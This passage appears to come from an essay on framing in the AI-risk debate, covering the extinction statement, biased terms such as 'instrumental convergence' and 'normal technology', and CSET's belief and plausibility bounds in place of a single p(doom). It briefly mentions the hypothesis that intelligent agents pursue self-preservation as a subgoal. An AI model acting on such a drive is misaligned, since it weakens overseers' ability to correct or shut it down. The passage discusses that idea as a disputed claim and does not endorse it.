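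Opponents can also use the same words and accept the same premise but want opposite things. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement on extinction that Kestin and Soares later put to their audience. Soares argues in his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill everyone, while the signatories' companies are trying to build it.

Vocabulary can also favour one side, as the name Lame Duck did in South Africa. Field's glossary defines instrumental convergence as "the tendency" of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, while Rosenberg and colleagues call it a "hypothesized tendency". Someone who learns Field's definition learns a disputed claim as fact. "Normal technology" has the opposite bias. A commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* complains that the phrase brings to mind smartphones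 and apps, although Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over time. The label "sceptic" annoyed some of the people it described, who considered a 1 per cent risk of extinction alarming.

Asking experts for a single "p(doom)", their probability of an AI catastrophe, may exaggerate how much they disagree. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* explains the problem with a six-sided die. One side has a star and three others might, so the chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 and at most 4 in 6. CSET recommends reporting both the lower figure ("belief") and the upper one ("plausibility"), because uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance rather than chance. Two experts might agree that the evidence supports a risk of at least 2 per cent and cannot rule out 40, but if a survey allows only one number, one may answer 2 and the other 40.
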